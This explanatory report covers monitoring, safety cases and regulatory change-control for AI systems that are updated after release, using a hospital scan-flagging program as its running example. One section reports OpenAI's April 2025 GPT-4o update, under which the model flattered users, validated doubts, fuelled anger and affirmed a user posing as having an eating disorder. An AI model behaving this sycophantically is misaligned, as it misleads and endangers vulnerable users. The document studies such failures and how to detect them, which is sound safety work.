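Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, instead test whether the error rate has stayed within its limit at each moment. They use another gambler, who bets that it hasn't. After each labelled case, the gambler's money is multiplied by

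1 + λ × (z − ε)

Here z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, ε is the limit, and λ sets the size of the bet. For the hospital, ε is 0.10. A λ of 5/9 suits a rise in the error rate to 15%. With that λ, each missed patient multiplies the money by 1.5, and each detected patient multiplies it by about 0.94.

Timans and colleagues run this test on several settings of a system at once. The hospital could test several thresholds for how suspicious a scan must look before the program flags it. If the current threshold missed too many patients, a lower one might still pass. If every threshold failed, the maker would need to change the program itself.

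This gambler loses money while the program is working well. After a year at 90% sensitivity, the money would typically be down to about 1/700 of a unit. If sensitivity then fell to 85%, the gambler would need nearly 11 months of diagnosed patients just to get back to 1. To shorten this delay, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every case and raising an alarm as soon as any test succeeds. For this gambler, that has the same effect as topping the money up to 1 whenever it falls below 1. The drawback is that this method will eventually raise a false alarm.

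### How long would the hospital wait?

Suppose sensitivity falls from 90% to 85% at a hospital that sees 50 patients a month with the disease. The hospital needs about 250 diagnosed patients to run a single statistical test with a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Collecting them takes five months. If each diagnosis arrives three months after the scan, the result comes after eight months.

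The gambler with topped-up money does slightly better on average. The hospital has to choose how much money should trigger the alarm:

| Alarm when money reaches | Average time between false alarms | Patients needed to notice the fall | Time to alarm, with late diagnoses | Extra patients missed by then |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 months | 80 | 4.5 months | 11 |
| 20 | 3 years | 180 | 6.5 months | 17 |
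| 100 | 17 years | 310 | 9 months | 23 |

Even the most sensitive setting lets the program miss 11 more patients than it should. Seven or eight of those misses are due to the three-month delay alone, which a better statistical test can't remove.

The settings are cautious because false alarms also cause problems. After an alarm, the hospital might switch the program off and have doctors read 5,000 scans a month unaided while the maker investigates. If false alarms led to this every six months, the staff would probably start ignoring the alarms.

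The maker would also have retrained the program several times before the alarm. In the middle row, the 180 patients come from about four monthly versions, all since replaced. The maker would know from the alarm that something had gone wrong, but not which retraining caused it or whether the current version still has the problem.

Late labels can also bias the result. When the program flags a patient who has the disease, further tests may confirm it within days, but the hospital discovers a missed case only after the patient becomes more ill. A monitor that used every diagnosis as soon as it arrived would therefore count nearly all the recent successes and almost none of the recent failures. To avoid this, the hospital should count only patients scanned at least three months ago, even though it already knows the results for some patients scanned since then.

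Smaller falls take much longer to notice. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) shows that the expected delay grows as the rise in error shrinks. For a fall from 90% to 88%, the single test would need about 1,500 diagnosed patients, about two and a half years' worth.

This is a serious problem for rare failures. If an update made the program miss every patient with the rare form of the disease, overall sensitivity would fall by only about two points, so the main monitor could take years to detect this. If the hospital monitors the rare form separately, it needs very few cases. With a normal miss rate of 10%, the chance of missing two such patients in a row is 1%. The hospital sees about one a month, so it could notice the problem in about five months, including the three-month delay. This works only if someone has thought to monitor that group.

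### Monitoring with few labels

*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of true labels needed by using a second model to supply provisional ones. It corrects for the second model's mistakes by comparing the provisional labels with the true ones where those exist.

Suppose the second model's labels give a program an error rate of 14% on 1,500 cases without true labels. On another 100 cases that do have true labels, the second model's labels give an error rate of 15%, but the real rate is 12%. The second model overstates the error by three points there, so the corrected estimate for the program is 11%. This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, but a good second model makes it more precise.

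The researchers tested this with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases at each step. In an image task with gradually increasing noise, the average error passed the limit at step 600. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for a monitor that used only the true labels. A monitor that used no labels raised no alarm during the experiment. In a question-answering task, the error passed the limit at step 280. Their monitor raised the alarm at about step 500, and the labels-only monitor at about step 530. These gains are modest, and in both tasks the error passed the limit well before any alarm. The experiments generally allowed a 25% risk of a false alarm, which is high for a medical device.

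A system can make its own labels misleading by changing the outcomes it predicts. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* discusses TREWS, a hospital warning system for sepsis. Its alerts made high-risk patients more likely to receive antibiotics, and fewer patients died. But if a warning leads to treatment that prevents the predicted illness, the correct warning looks like a false one in the record. As doctors trust the system more, they may act on more of its warnings, and its apparent accuracy could fall because those warnings help prevent illness.

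### When an update breaks the monitor

A monitor that relies on a network's confidence or internal activations needs an accurate reference for their normal values, and retraining can change those values. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in image networks that keep adjusting their weights during use, without labels.

Their monitor counts how many of the network's answers are uncertain. Suppose that at release, 8% of all answers were uncertain but correct. If 30% are uncertain now, at least about 22% of all answers are probably wrong. The monitor uses this figure, with an allowance for chance, as its lower limit on the error rate.

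Schirmer and colleagues test several adaptation methods, including TENT, which trains the network to be more confident. If the monitor kept its original definition of "unsure", the number of unsure predictions could fall even as the network made more mistakes. The researchers therefore run each new version of the network on the same 1,000 labelled examples from before release and reset the definition.

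With this correction, the monitor detected severe image noise in under 25 steps for all the adaptation methods in the main test. It also detected a network that gave the same answer to every image because its learning rate was too high. But for methods that adapt only the last layer, the alarm failed even under severe noise, because the network's confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough. A measure based on internal activations worked better for these methods.

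The lower limit also depends on the assumption that, roughly, the share of unsure but correct answers does not grow much unless the share of confident but wrong answers grows too. This held in most of the experiments, but checking it requires labels from current use, which the monitor is meant to work without. At the hospital, the 1,000 examples would all come from the old scanner, so resetting the definition on them might not make it right for the new scanner.

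The method for estimating accuracy from signs of change has the same problem. After each retraining, the maker would have to remeasure the detector's error rates and the network's accuracy on familiar and changed images. This is much less work than verifying the whole system again, provided the maker has kept the labelled images.

### Releasing in stages and going back

In a staged release, the maker gives an update to a few users first and extends it to others only if nothing has gone wrong. If something has, the maker rolls everyone back to the previous version.

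A staged release also helps identify the cause of a problem. If the maker assigns users to the two versions at random, both versions run under the same conditions at the same time, so a consistent difference between them must come from the update. To find out why sensitivity dropped in June, after both a retraining and a change of scanner, the hospital could run the April and May versions on every scan from the new scanner and show doctors the results of only one. The retraining would be an unlikely cause if both versions did badly, but if only the May version did, the maker should roll it back.

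Each stage must last long enough for feedback to arrive, which means more than three months at the hospital. A first stage covering 1% of patients would include only one person with the disease every two months. Staged release is therefore far more useful for a product with millions of users and quick feedback.

The maker can roll back to an old version only if it has kept everything that affects that version's behaviour. For an agent, this includes its memory, instructions and tools as well as its weights. A rollback can't recover a payment or undo a missed diagnosis. And if the environment has changed, the old version may perform worse than the new one.

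### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, within days of releasing it to everyone, although it had tested the update on a small group of users, monitored it after release and had an earlier version to return to. The company described what happened in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* and, in more detail, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

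The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and more recent data. One change added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In its early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy (flattering users and agreeing with them too readily). People sometimes prefer an agreeable answer to a better one, so the new reward probably made sycophancy worse.

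Before release, the model generally did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but sycophancy wasn't on their list of things to check, and none of the tests used to decide on the release measured it. OpenAI relied on the favourable numbers over the testers' impressions and released the model.

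The release began on 24 April and finished the next day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users complained of excessive praise, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the model had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In one case that *The User Is Always… a Genius!* credits to Bloomberg, a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations. ChatGPT's reply included "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger; it forges me anew".

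OpenAI studied user feedback and its own data over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the model's standing instructions, which reduced much of the problem without retraining. On Monday it began returning to the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to avoid causing new faults.

This was much faster than the hospital could manage, because ChatGPT has so many users and they could see the problem in its answers. But more users in the earlier trial might not have helped, because the trial measured approval through thumbs-up ratings, users' preferences between answers and how much they used the model. A sycophantic model can score well on all of these, so a sequential test of the approval ratings could have run for months without raising an alarm.

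OpenAI promised to change how it approves updates. Problems with behaviour, including deception, unreliability and personality, could block a release even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and the metrics looked good. The company said it was adding tests for sycophancy, would give more weight to hands-on testing, and would let some users volunteer to try certain updates early. It also planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight than immediate reactions when using feedback.

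The company had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle. It said that in future it would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations. This should help users recognise and report changes in behaviour, which matters most for problems that none of the company's tests measure.

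## How is a safety argument kept up to date?

When a monitor raises an alarm, or the hospital buys a scanner, the maker must work out which of its old evidence still applies. A folder of test reports makes this hard because it doesn't show which conclusions depend on each result. An assurance case, which engineers often call a safety case, is a structured argument that shows these connections. Habli, Alexander and Hawkins explain in *Safety Cases* that new defence, nuclear and rail systems in the UK need a safety case before they can be approved.

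A safety argument forms a tree. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of software for a heating system. The top claim is that the software is safe at all times. The claims below it are that the control function is safe, supported by simulation; that the monitoring function is safe, supported by testing; and that the two functions are independent, supported by a formal proof. Each claim can also depend on assumptions, such as assumptions about the conditions in which the system will operate.

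A fixed argument goes out of date when those assumptions stop being true. In the slides *Dynamic Reasoning for Safety Assurance*, Habli lists what a safety argument typically relies on, including the design, the environment, the list of hazards and the estimates of risk, and notes that all of it can change and often does. The slides also show pages from a Boeing 757 handbook next to the same pages with a pilot's annotations, which illustrates that people may already be using a system differently from how its documents describe it.

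*Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Denney, Menzies and Pai, 2023) reports that traditional practice usually treats a safety argument that needs updating after the system enters service as invalid from the start. By that standard, every argument about the hospital's program would prove invalid within a month.

### What the new scanner changes

In a dynamic assurance case, software stores the links between claims, evidence and assumptions. Suppose the maker claims that the program is acceptably safe for flagging scans at this hospital, and supports this with five smaller claims. When someone reports that the hospital has a different make of scanner, the software follows the links from the broken assumptions and reopens the claims that depend on them.

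| Claim | Evidence | Recorded assumption | After the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program flags enough of the patients with the disease | It flagged 180 of 200 in the test | Scans come from the old make of scanner | Reopened |
| It raises few enough false alarms | Results for healthy patients in the same test | Scans come from the old make of scanner | Reopened |
| Slight noise doesn't change its answers | A proof for 200 known scans | New scans resemble those 200 | Reopened |
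| A doctor reads every flagged scan within 24 hours | A runtime monitor that checks the log | The log is complete | Kept |
| The software that runs the network can't crash | A computer-checked proof | The code hasn't changed | Kept |

A reopened claim may still be true, but the maker no longer has evidence for it. The three reopened claims take very different amounts of time to settle. Repeating the noise proof on 200 scans from the new scanner takes at most about five and a half hours. Checking the claim about false alarms might take a few weeks, because healthy patients are plentiful and further tests can soon clear the ones wrongly flagged. Checking the sensitivity claim takes seven months, because it takes four months to scan 200 patients with the disease and three more for the last diagnoses to arrive.

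Meanwhile, the maker can narrow the main claim to scans from the old make of scanner, and the guard that checks the make can enforce this limit. The program can still analyse scans from the new scanner in the background, so that the maker can compare its results with the diagnoses.

The dynamic case saves the maker from repeating work on the last two claims and shows from the first day that sensitivity will delay everything, but it doesn't make diagnoses arrive any sooner.

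### From paper to live measurements

Methods for tracing a change through a safety argument predate the term "dynamic safety case". *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance* described a process, supported by software, for working out which parts of a safety case a challenge affects. Later, *Dynamic Safety Cases for Through-Life Safety Assurance* (Denney, Pai and Habli, 2015) connected the argument to measurements from the system in use.

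Habli's slides describe a repeating cycle in which engineers identify the uncertain parts of the argument, monitor quantities relevant to them, check whether the results have crossed a threshold, and respond. The response can follow rules written in advance. In one example, a branch of the argument depends on air traffic staying below a certain density, and the software removes that branch if traffic doesn't. Under another rule, an engineer gets an urgent task whenever confidence in a claim falls too low.

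Denney and colleagues colour the claims green, orange or red by how much confidence the evidence supports, and use simple rules to pass the colours up the tree. A claim is green only if every claim below it is green. The new scanner would turn three of the hospital's five claims orange, which would turn the main claim orange too. If the new test then showed a sensitivity of 60%, the first claim would turn red. Their strict rule makes the main claim red if any claim below it is red, but their permissive rule wouldn't in this case, because other claims are still green. The hospital needs the strict rule, because software that never crashes doesn't make up for missed diagnoses.

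Colours don't show how much more dangerous the system has become. Denney and Pai (2024), in *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance*, raise this problem because of practical drift. Suppose an airport lets self-taxiing aircraft stray a little further from the centre line in good weather so that they leave the runway faster. If no accidents follow, the looser limit starts to look safe, even though the risk has risen and parts of the safety argument are now false.

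Denney and colleagues propose attaching a number to each safety measure and comparing it with events in use. Suppose the original estimate is that a backup system fails in 10 of 1,000 missions. Engineers would then expect about two failures in the next 200 missions. If they see five, the new estimate is 15 in 1,200, or 1.25%, and they use it to recalculate the risk of an accident. Denney and colleagues suggest improving the weak part or accepting the extra risk if the total is still within the approved target, and stopping operation if it isn't.

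### An argument that completes itself

ENTRUST, a method from Calinescu and colleagues, goes further by having software finish the argument. Engineers write as much of it as they can before release and leave blanks for evidence that isn't available yet. Each time the system reconfigures itself, it generates that evidence and fills in the blanks.

The researchers tried this on a simulated underwater vehicle with three sensors. The vehicle had to take at least 20 accurate measurements in every 10 metres without using too much energy, and to stop if it couldn't find a suitable configuration within two seconds of a change. The engineers verified the stopping rule in advance. During the mission, one sensor slowed from four measurements a second to one. With its old settings, the vehicle would then have taken only 13 measurements in every 10 metres. It checked all 147 combinations of speed and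 active sensors, discarded those that broke a requirement, and switched to a different pair of sensors at a slightly higher speed. The calculations that justified this choice went into the safety argument.

Checking all the combinations took less than 1.5 seconds. In a second trial, on a currency trading system that could choose between suppliers' services, checking took less than two seconds. The time grows exponentially as engineers add sensors or services, so the researchers consider this version suitable for up to hundreds of configurations. They judged the finished arguments themselves and assumed that the requirements were correct.

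ENTRUST is still the clearest demonstration that a safety argument can be kept up to date as a system changes. But the vehicle only chose from a list of settings, and a model could predict the effect of each one. Retraining the hospital's program produces weights that weren't listed in advance, and no formula predicts how many patients the program will miss with them.

### What the 2025 framework automated

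*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, published in November 2025, describes a single framework for a system's whole life. Before release, engineers label each claim with the monitors that check it and the estimated cost of replacing its evidence. During operation, an alarm from one of these monitors reopens the claim. After an update, an impact analysis sorts the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and the engineers use the cost and the danger involved to decide which claims to re-establish first.

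Most of this is a design, but the researchers automated one step with a plugin for PRISM, a program that calculates the probability of events in a model. Whenever an engineer saves a changed list of properties, the plugin reruns PRISM and regenerates the matching part of the argument. Engineers still have to manually add the labels and any results from the other verification tool in the study.

The case study was a model of a robot that patrols a nuclear store, slows down at warning-level radiation and stops at critical levels. The tools verified, among other things, that its safety controller can't get stuck, and the plugin turned the PRISM results into an argument. The robot doesn't learn, and the researchers leave learning components to future work, along with the monitoring and update phases, which a learning system needs most.

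The study also contains an error that regeneration can't catch. One requirement is that warning-level radiation always makes the robot switch to its cautious mode. The printed formula instead requires every mission to have both warning-level radiation and the cautious mode at some point. In the paper's model, about two-thirds of missions never encounter raised radiation, so a perfect controller would fail this check. The plugin can rerun the formula, but a person has to notice that it doesn't match the requirement.

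### Can a changed system inherit a safety claim?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommended safety cases for the most advanced general-purpose models but left open when and how developers should update them after release. Cârlan and colleagues then proposed dynamic safety cases for these models. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the proposal as linking claims to live safety indicators and partly automating revisions to the argument. The proposal's worked example concerns cyber capabilities. Such a case might claim that a model can't carry out a certain kind of attack, and the claim would be reopened if a later version scored too high on a hacking test.

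Lee and colleagues point out that when a company builds products on someone else's model, the supplier may update the model without notice, and the company can't trace the consequences of a change it doesn't know about.

A safety case can at least state when it expires. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) recommends that developers specify the model version, setting and level of capability for which their argument holds, and list the events that require a new assessment. These events include a model update, a jump in capability or wider deployment. This is basic practice in other industries, but *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) finds that writing on safety cases for AI alignment has left out the period after release. The paper suggests this may be why some critics think a developer can stop testing once the case is written.

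In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study systems that predict the results of their actions before acting. They use the term "assurance renewal" for the problem of deciding which parts of a safety argument still hold after such a system changes. A new model of how the world behaves can invalidate the safety margins and guards that rely on its predictions, while new sensors or software can invalidate proofs about timing. The researchers insist that successful adaptation is not evidence that the system is still safe. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that a minor change to a robot may need only tests of the affected claims, but a change to its body, physical authority or core behaviour may require a new evaluation of the whole system.

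An updated system can inherit earlier safety evidence more easily when its parts have clear boundaries. Zheng and colleagues recommend writing a contract for each learned component that states the conditions the component requires and the properties its output should have, and issuing a new version of the contract whenever the model or its data changes. If a car's retrained camera network still meets the old contract, the engineers can keep their proof about the brakes.

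Retraining is the hard case because it can alter behaviour that nobody meant to change. An engineer can often argue that a new scanner or tool leaves some claims unaffected, but retraining puts every claim about what the network does in doubt unless the new weights are inside a region certified for that claim. Claims about a fixed guard still hold if they don't depend on the weights. For everything else, the tree of claims provides a good list of what to test again, though the list will probably be long.

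### Missing links and convenient evidence

A dynamic case can reopen a claim only if someone has recorded what the claim depends on. In the hospital's table, the claim that the software can't crash could depend on the scanner, even though the two seem unrelated. Suppose the proof covers only files under 64 megabytes, as Anthropic's October proofs did, and the new scanner produces larger ones. Because nobody recorded this limit, the claim stays green even though the proof doesn't cover the new files. The claim about doctors could also fail if the new scanner causes so many false alarms that they can't read every flagged scan in time.

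In *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy offer a partial remedy by systematically analysing the safety argument to work out what to monitor. An engineer who analysed the crash proof this way would probably find the file limit. The doctors' workload is harder to find because it connects two branches of the tree that look separate.

Recording every conceivable link would mean that each change reopens nearly everything. This already happens to some extent. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* cites an earlier review, which found that impact analyses tend to be too pessimistic and that engineers still do most of the maintenance by hand.

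Another objection is that people who write a safety case look for evidence that supports it. The inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft, which Habli quotes, warned of "a culture of 'paper safety' at the expense of real safety". Automation could make this worse by filling each gap in the evidence with the same kind of favourable result. If OpenAI had kept a dynamic safety case for GPT-4o based on its release tests, every claim could have continued to appear supported during the April update, because none of the tests measured sycophancy.

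One response is to list the reasons a claim might be false and monitor for them. Denney and Pai mention earlier work that derives monitors from such counterarguments. In the hospital example, one counterargument would be that the program misses the rare form of the disease, which leads to the separate monitor for patients who have it. Outside reviewers can also help because they have less reason to want the claim to be true, but neither approach helps with a failure that nobody has thought of.

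There is also little direct evidence that fully automatic re-certification works. Wang and colleagues call the evidence sparse for the continuously updated systems they study. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) sorted 262 papers relevant to validating AI agents by their main concern, and only 14 were mainly about whether a system's behaviour stays valid over time. Habli and colleagues observe that supporters of even ordinary safety cases have relied on theory and plausible common-sense arguments.

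## How do regulators allow changes without a new approval each time?

A maker with good evidence for an update may still have to wait for permission to release it. In the United States, a company generally has to file a new application with the FDA before making a change that could significantly affect a medical device's safety or effectiveness. If each monthly retraining of the hospital's program counted as such a change, the maker would have to file 12 applications a year.

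The FDA reviews a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The maker can then make any change listed in the plan without seeking a new approval, as long as it tests the change as the plan describes.

### From a discussion paper to a law

The FDA proposed these plans in a discussion paper in April 2019. Congress gave them a legal basis in December 2022, in a law that covers every type of medical device. In April 2023, the FDA issued draft guidance for devices that use machine learning. The final version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), followed on 4 December 2024 and applies to all devices that use AI. Healthcare Dive reported that the AI devices on the US market at the time were locked.

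The agency reissued the guidance on 18 August 2025. The December version was already final, although National Law Review's *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (2025) treats it as preliminary. The August update removed references to the Biden administration's AI policy, according to The FDA Group's *RA/QA News Roll* (2025). The plan still has the same three parts.

Unlike the 2022 law, the guidance isn't binding. Plans are also optional. The FDA's webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that a maker can still file a separate application for each significant change.

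### What a plan contains

The first part, the description of modifications, lists each planned change and the performance it should achieve. The FDA recommends including only a limited number of specific changes that the maker can test. The maker also states how often it expects to update the device, whether people or software will apply the updates, and whether every customer will get the same version.

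Suitable changes include retraining on new data to improve accuracy, accepting images from another make of scanner, and improving performance for a particular group within the approved patient population. The maker of the hospital's program could therefore list both the monthly retraining and the new scanner.

The second part, the modification protocol, explains how the maker will carry out each change. It covers:

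- data management, including how the maker will keep test data separate from training data and add newer cases
- retraining, including what prompts it
- performance evaluation, including the measures, the statistical tests and the results needed to pass
- update procedures, including how the maker will inform users and monitor the new version

The FDA recommends comparing each new version with both the original device and the last modified version. This combines two of the approval policies that Feng and colleagues studied, Baseline and Reset. The combination stops a device from becoming much worse than the original, but a series of small losses could still undo the gains from earlier updates. The guidance doesn't set margins for these comparisons, so the maker proposes them and the FDA reviews them.

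If a version fails its test and the maker can't resolve the failure, the maker must record it and not release the change. *Small Change* (Baumhardt, 2025) points out that the maker may test again if it traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. This is reasonable if, say, a file of test images was corrupted. A looser reading would give poor updates a second chance to pass by luck.

The third part, the impact assessment, sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. The combined effect matters because changes that look good separately can do harm together, as OpenAI concluded about its GPT-4o update.

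Under a plan, the maker still has to produce the same evidence it would otherwise have sent to the FDA, but keeps it on file. This saves waiting for the regulator, though the maker must still wait for enough diagnosed patients.

### Which changes fall outside?

A listed change has to keep the device within its intended use, and usually within its approved indications, meaning the conditions and patients it is for. The FDA illustrates the boundary with invented examples:

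| Device | Change the plan covers | Change that needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable | Retraining that reduces false alarms and keeps sensitivity within a set margin | Claiming to predict instability before it begins |
| Program that analyses skin lesions for doctors | Running on two more smartphones with suitable cameras | Using a thermal camera, or advising patients directly |
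| Program that recommends ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Program that checks feeding tubes on chest X-rays | Higher sensitivity and more makes of X-ray machine | Detecting a collapsed lung |

In the first example, retraining happens to give the monitor a useful new ability, but the maker can't advertise it under the plan because the plan contains no test for predictions. In the ventilator example, the change is on the list, but the maker couldn't follow the protocol.

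Releasing a significant change outside the plan can make the device illegal to sell, and the FDA can seize it. Changing the plan generally requires a new application.

Another rule limits bio-creep between products. Makers bring many devices to the US market by showing that they are substantially equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, before any changes under the plan. Otherwise, one company's small losses in performance could become another company's starting point. An updated version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later application.

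The guidance also allows updates that software applies automatically, which the FDA calls continuous learning. The agency considers these updates more complex and suggests that makers set boundaries on what they can change. A certified region could be one such boundary, at least for a small network or the last layer of a large one.

### One device and its second version

IMVARIA's Fibresolve analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. The FDA authorised Fibresolve in 2024, together with a change plan. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company used the plan to produce version 2.

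Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combines the two networks' results. When the extra information is missing, the device uses version 1. The plan required version 2 to meet version 1's targets of a sensitivity above 30% and a specificity above 80%. Neither measure could be more than ten percentage points lower than in version 1.

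The company ran both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the disease whom it flagged | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) |
| Other patients whom it correctly left unflagged | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) |

Version 2 passed. Its sensitivity was 3.6 points higher, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 points lower to 9.1 points higher, so a ten-point loss was very unlikely.

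The evidence that version 2 is better is much weaker. The two versions disagreed on only ten patients, and the published totals imply that version 2 was right about eight of them. The gambler who bets half the money on each disagreement would finish with about 6.4 units, well short of the 20 needed to accept the update as an improvement. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues also describe the gains as modest. On thin-slice scans, the kind the device is meant for, version 2 found one more of the 40 patients with the disease than version 1 did.

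The margin was also generous. A ten-point loss would have meant missing about eight of the 34 patients that version 1 found, nearly a quarter. A margin that wide is easier to test with 83 patients, but doctors might not accept such a loss.

The study that supported version 1's authorisation used the same 300 patients. Reusing them made the comparison fair, because both versions were tested on the same cases and none of the patients were in the training data. Reusing them once probably did little harm, but testing versions 3 to 10 on them too would risk overfitting. The cases date from 2005 to 2018, so they can't show how well either version works with patients and scanners that have changed since then.

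In patients whose lung capacity was still good, both versions had a sensitivity of only 11.8%. The update met every condition in its plan but did not improve detection of the cases that are hardest to recognise. The study comes from the maker, but it is an unusually detailed public account of a plan in use.

### How many devices have plans, and what can the public see?

Few devices have a predetermined change control plan so far. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* examined the 168 devices that the agency authorised in 2024 and found plans for 28 (16.7%). Fifteen of the 28 were radiology devices, and US companies made 17 of the 28. Most of these authorisations came before the agency's final guidance on these plans, so the share may have risen since.

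The FDA recommends that the public summary of a device describe the planned changes, the tests, the performance each change must achieve and how users will hear about it. The maker can leave out trade secrets, so a hospital might know that its program can change but not exactly how much worse a new version is allowed to be.

Public summaries often leave out other details too. Only 77 of the 168 reported the sex, race or ethnicity of the patients in their data. Without this information, an outsider can't tell whether a later version was tested on the kinds of patients a hospital sees.

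The law firm Ropes & Gray says that preparing a plan takes a lot of work, and that it isn't clear whether changes will reach patients sooner as a result. It also says that companies may get different advice, because the FDA encourages them to discuss difficult cases, such as automatic updates, with its reviewers in advance. Some companies may decide that a plan isn't worth the trouble.

Generative AI makes plans harder to write, because a program that produces free text can change in many more ways than one that flags scans. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) reported in April that the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, mostly with fixed algorithms, but none that used generative AI. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which it said may bring unique risks. Lenz's *Regulating a Moving Target* (2026) counts 26 questions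 in the discussion paper, including some on monitoring after release and AI agents.

Regulators have not settled what to do when a language model judges the updates. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) notes that the guidance on plans sets no standards for such judges, and that the discussion paper doesn't specify what evidence an update chosen by one would need. The 2026 paper proposes an independent clinical evaluation of the update. This would be slower, but without it, a judge that shares the updated model's mistakes could approve them.

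### The European Union's rule

The EU's AI Act uses a similar idea for high-risk systems, which include medical devices that need outside review and software that screens job applicants. These systems must go through a conformity assessment, which checks that they meet the Act's requirements, before release and again after any substantial modification. A modification is substantial if the maker did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment and it either affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose.

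Under Article 43 of the Act, changes to a system that keeps learning, and to its performance, don't count as substantial modifications if the maker determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation for the first assessment. The maker must also explain how the system will keep meeting the requirements.

The Act adds a duty to deal with feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs influence what it learns next. The duty would apply to the hospital if its program learned mainly from patients the program had flagged. If the hospital made a substantial modification to the program itself, it would take on the maker's legal duties.

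For many high-risk uses outside regulated products, the maker carries out the conformity assessment itself. It would then judge its own list of future changes, whereas the FDA reviews a US plan before approving it. For most medical devices with AI, an outside body does the assessment.

The EU also has a separate law for medical devices, under which an update may count as a significant change and require a new assessment. According to *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, the cost and paperwork often lead makers to sell a model that doesn't change. The proposed reform would add change plans to that law. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) attributes part of the difference between the EU and US systems to the US practice of leaving such rules to each sector's agency. RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*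 reports that an international forum of device regulators has agreed on principles for these plans, so the two approaches may become more similar.

The AI Act's high-risk rules were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. On that timetable, no maker has yet had to rely on the exception for learning systems, and it is unclear how detailed a list of changes assessors will expect.

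### Full assessments and lighter tests for general-purpose models

The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. They include extra duties for models that pose systemic risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Companies can show that they meet these duties by following the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025.

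A company that signs the Code does a full risk assessment before it releases such a model, and sends the EU's AI Office a model report that explains why the risks are acceptable. It also runs lighter tests, which can be automated, at trigger points throughout the model's life. The company chooses and justifies these points, which can depend on the time since the last test, the amount of training, the stage of development, or who has access to the model and what tools it can use.

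After release, the company must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the original justification no longer holds. The Code's examples include a serious incident, and further training or new tools that materially change what the model can do. Such an update requires another full assessment. If a deliberate change to the model triggers the update, the company must finish both the assessment and the update before releasing the change. For its most capable models, the company must also update the report at least every six months, though there are exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed.

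This division of labour is sensible because automated tests can run often, and a worrying result can prompt slower work by experts. But the lighter tests miss any problem they don't measure. The Code also focuses on a few severe risks, such as help with weapons and cyberattacks, so OpenAI's sycophantic update of April 2025 might not have triggered any action under it.

### One developer's triggers

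Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* shows how a developer can set such triggers itself. The version of May 2025 required a comprehensive assessment when either of two things had happened since the last one:

- the model's effective compute, a measure that combines the amount of training with improvements in method, had grown at least fourfold
- six months' worth of fine-tuning and other ways of drawing out the model's abilities had accumulated

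The second trigger is more useful for a learning system, because many small improvements can add up to set it off. In the third version of the policy, from February 2026, Anthropic moved to reporting on the risks of its models every three to six months. It also committed to publishing additional analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

A schedule doesn't depend on anyone noticing a change, and outsiders can easily check it. But it can be slow. A model updated every five hours would go through more than 400 versions in three months.

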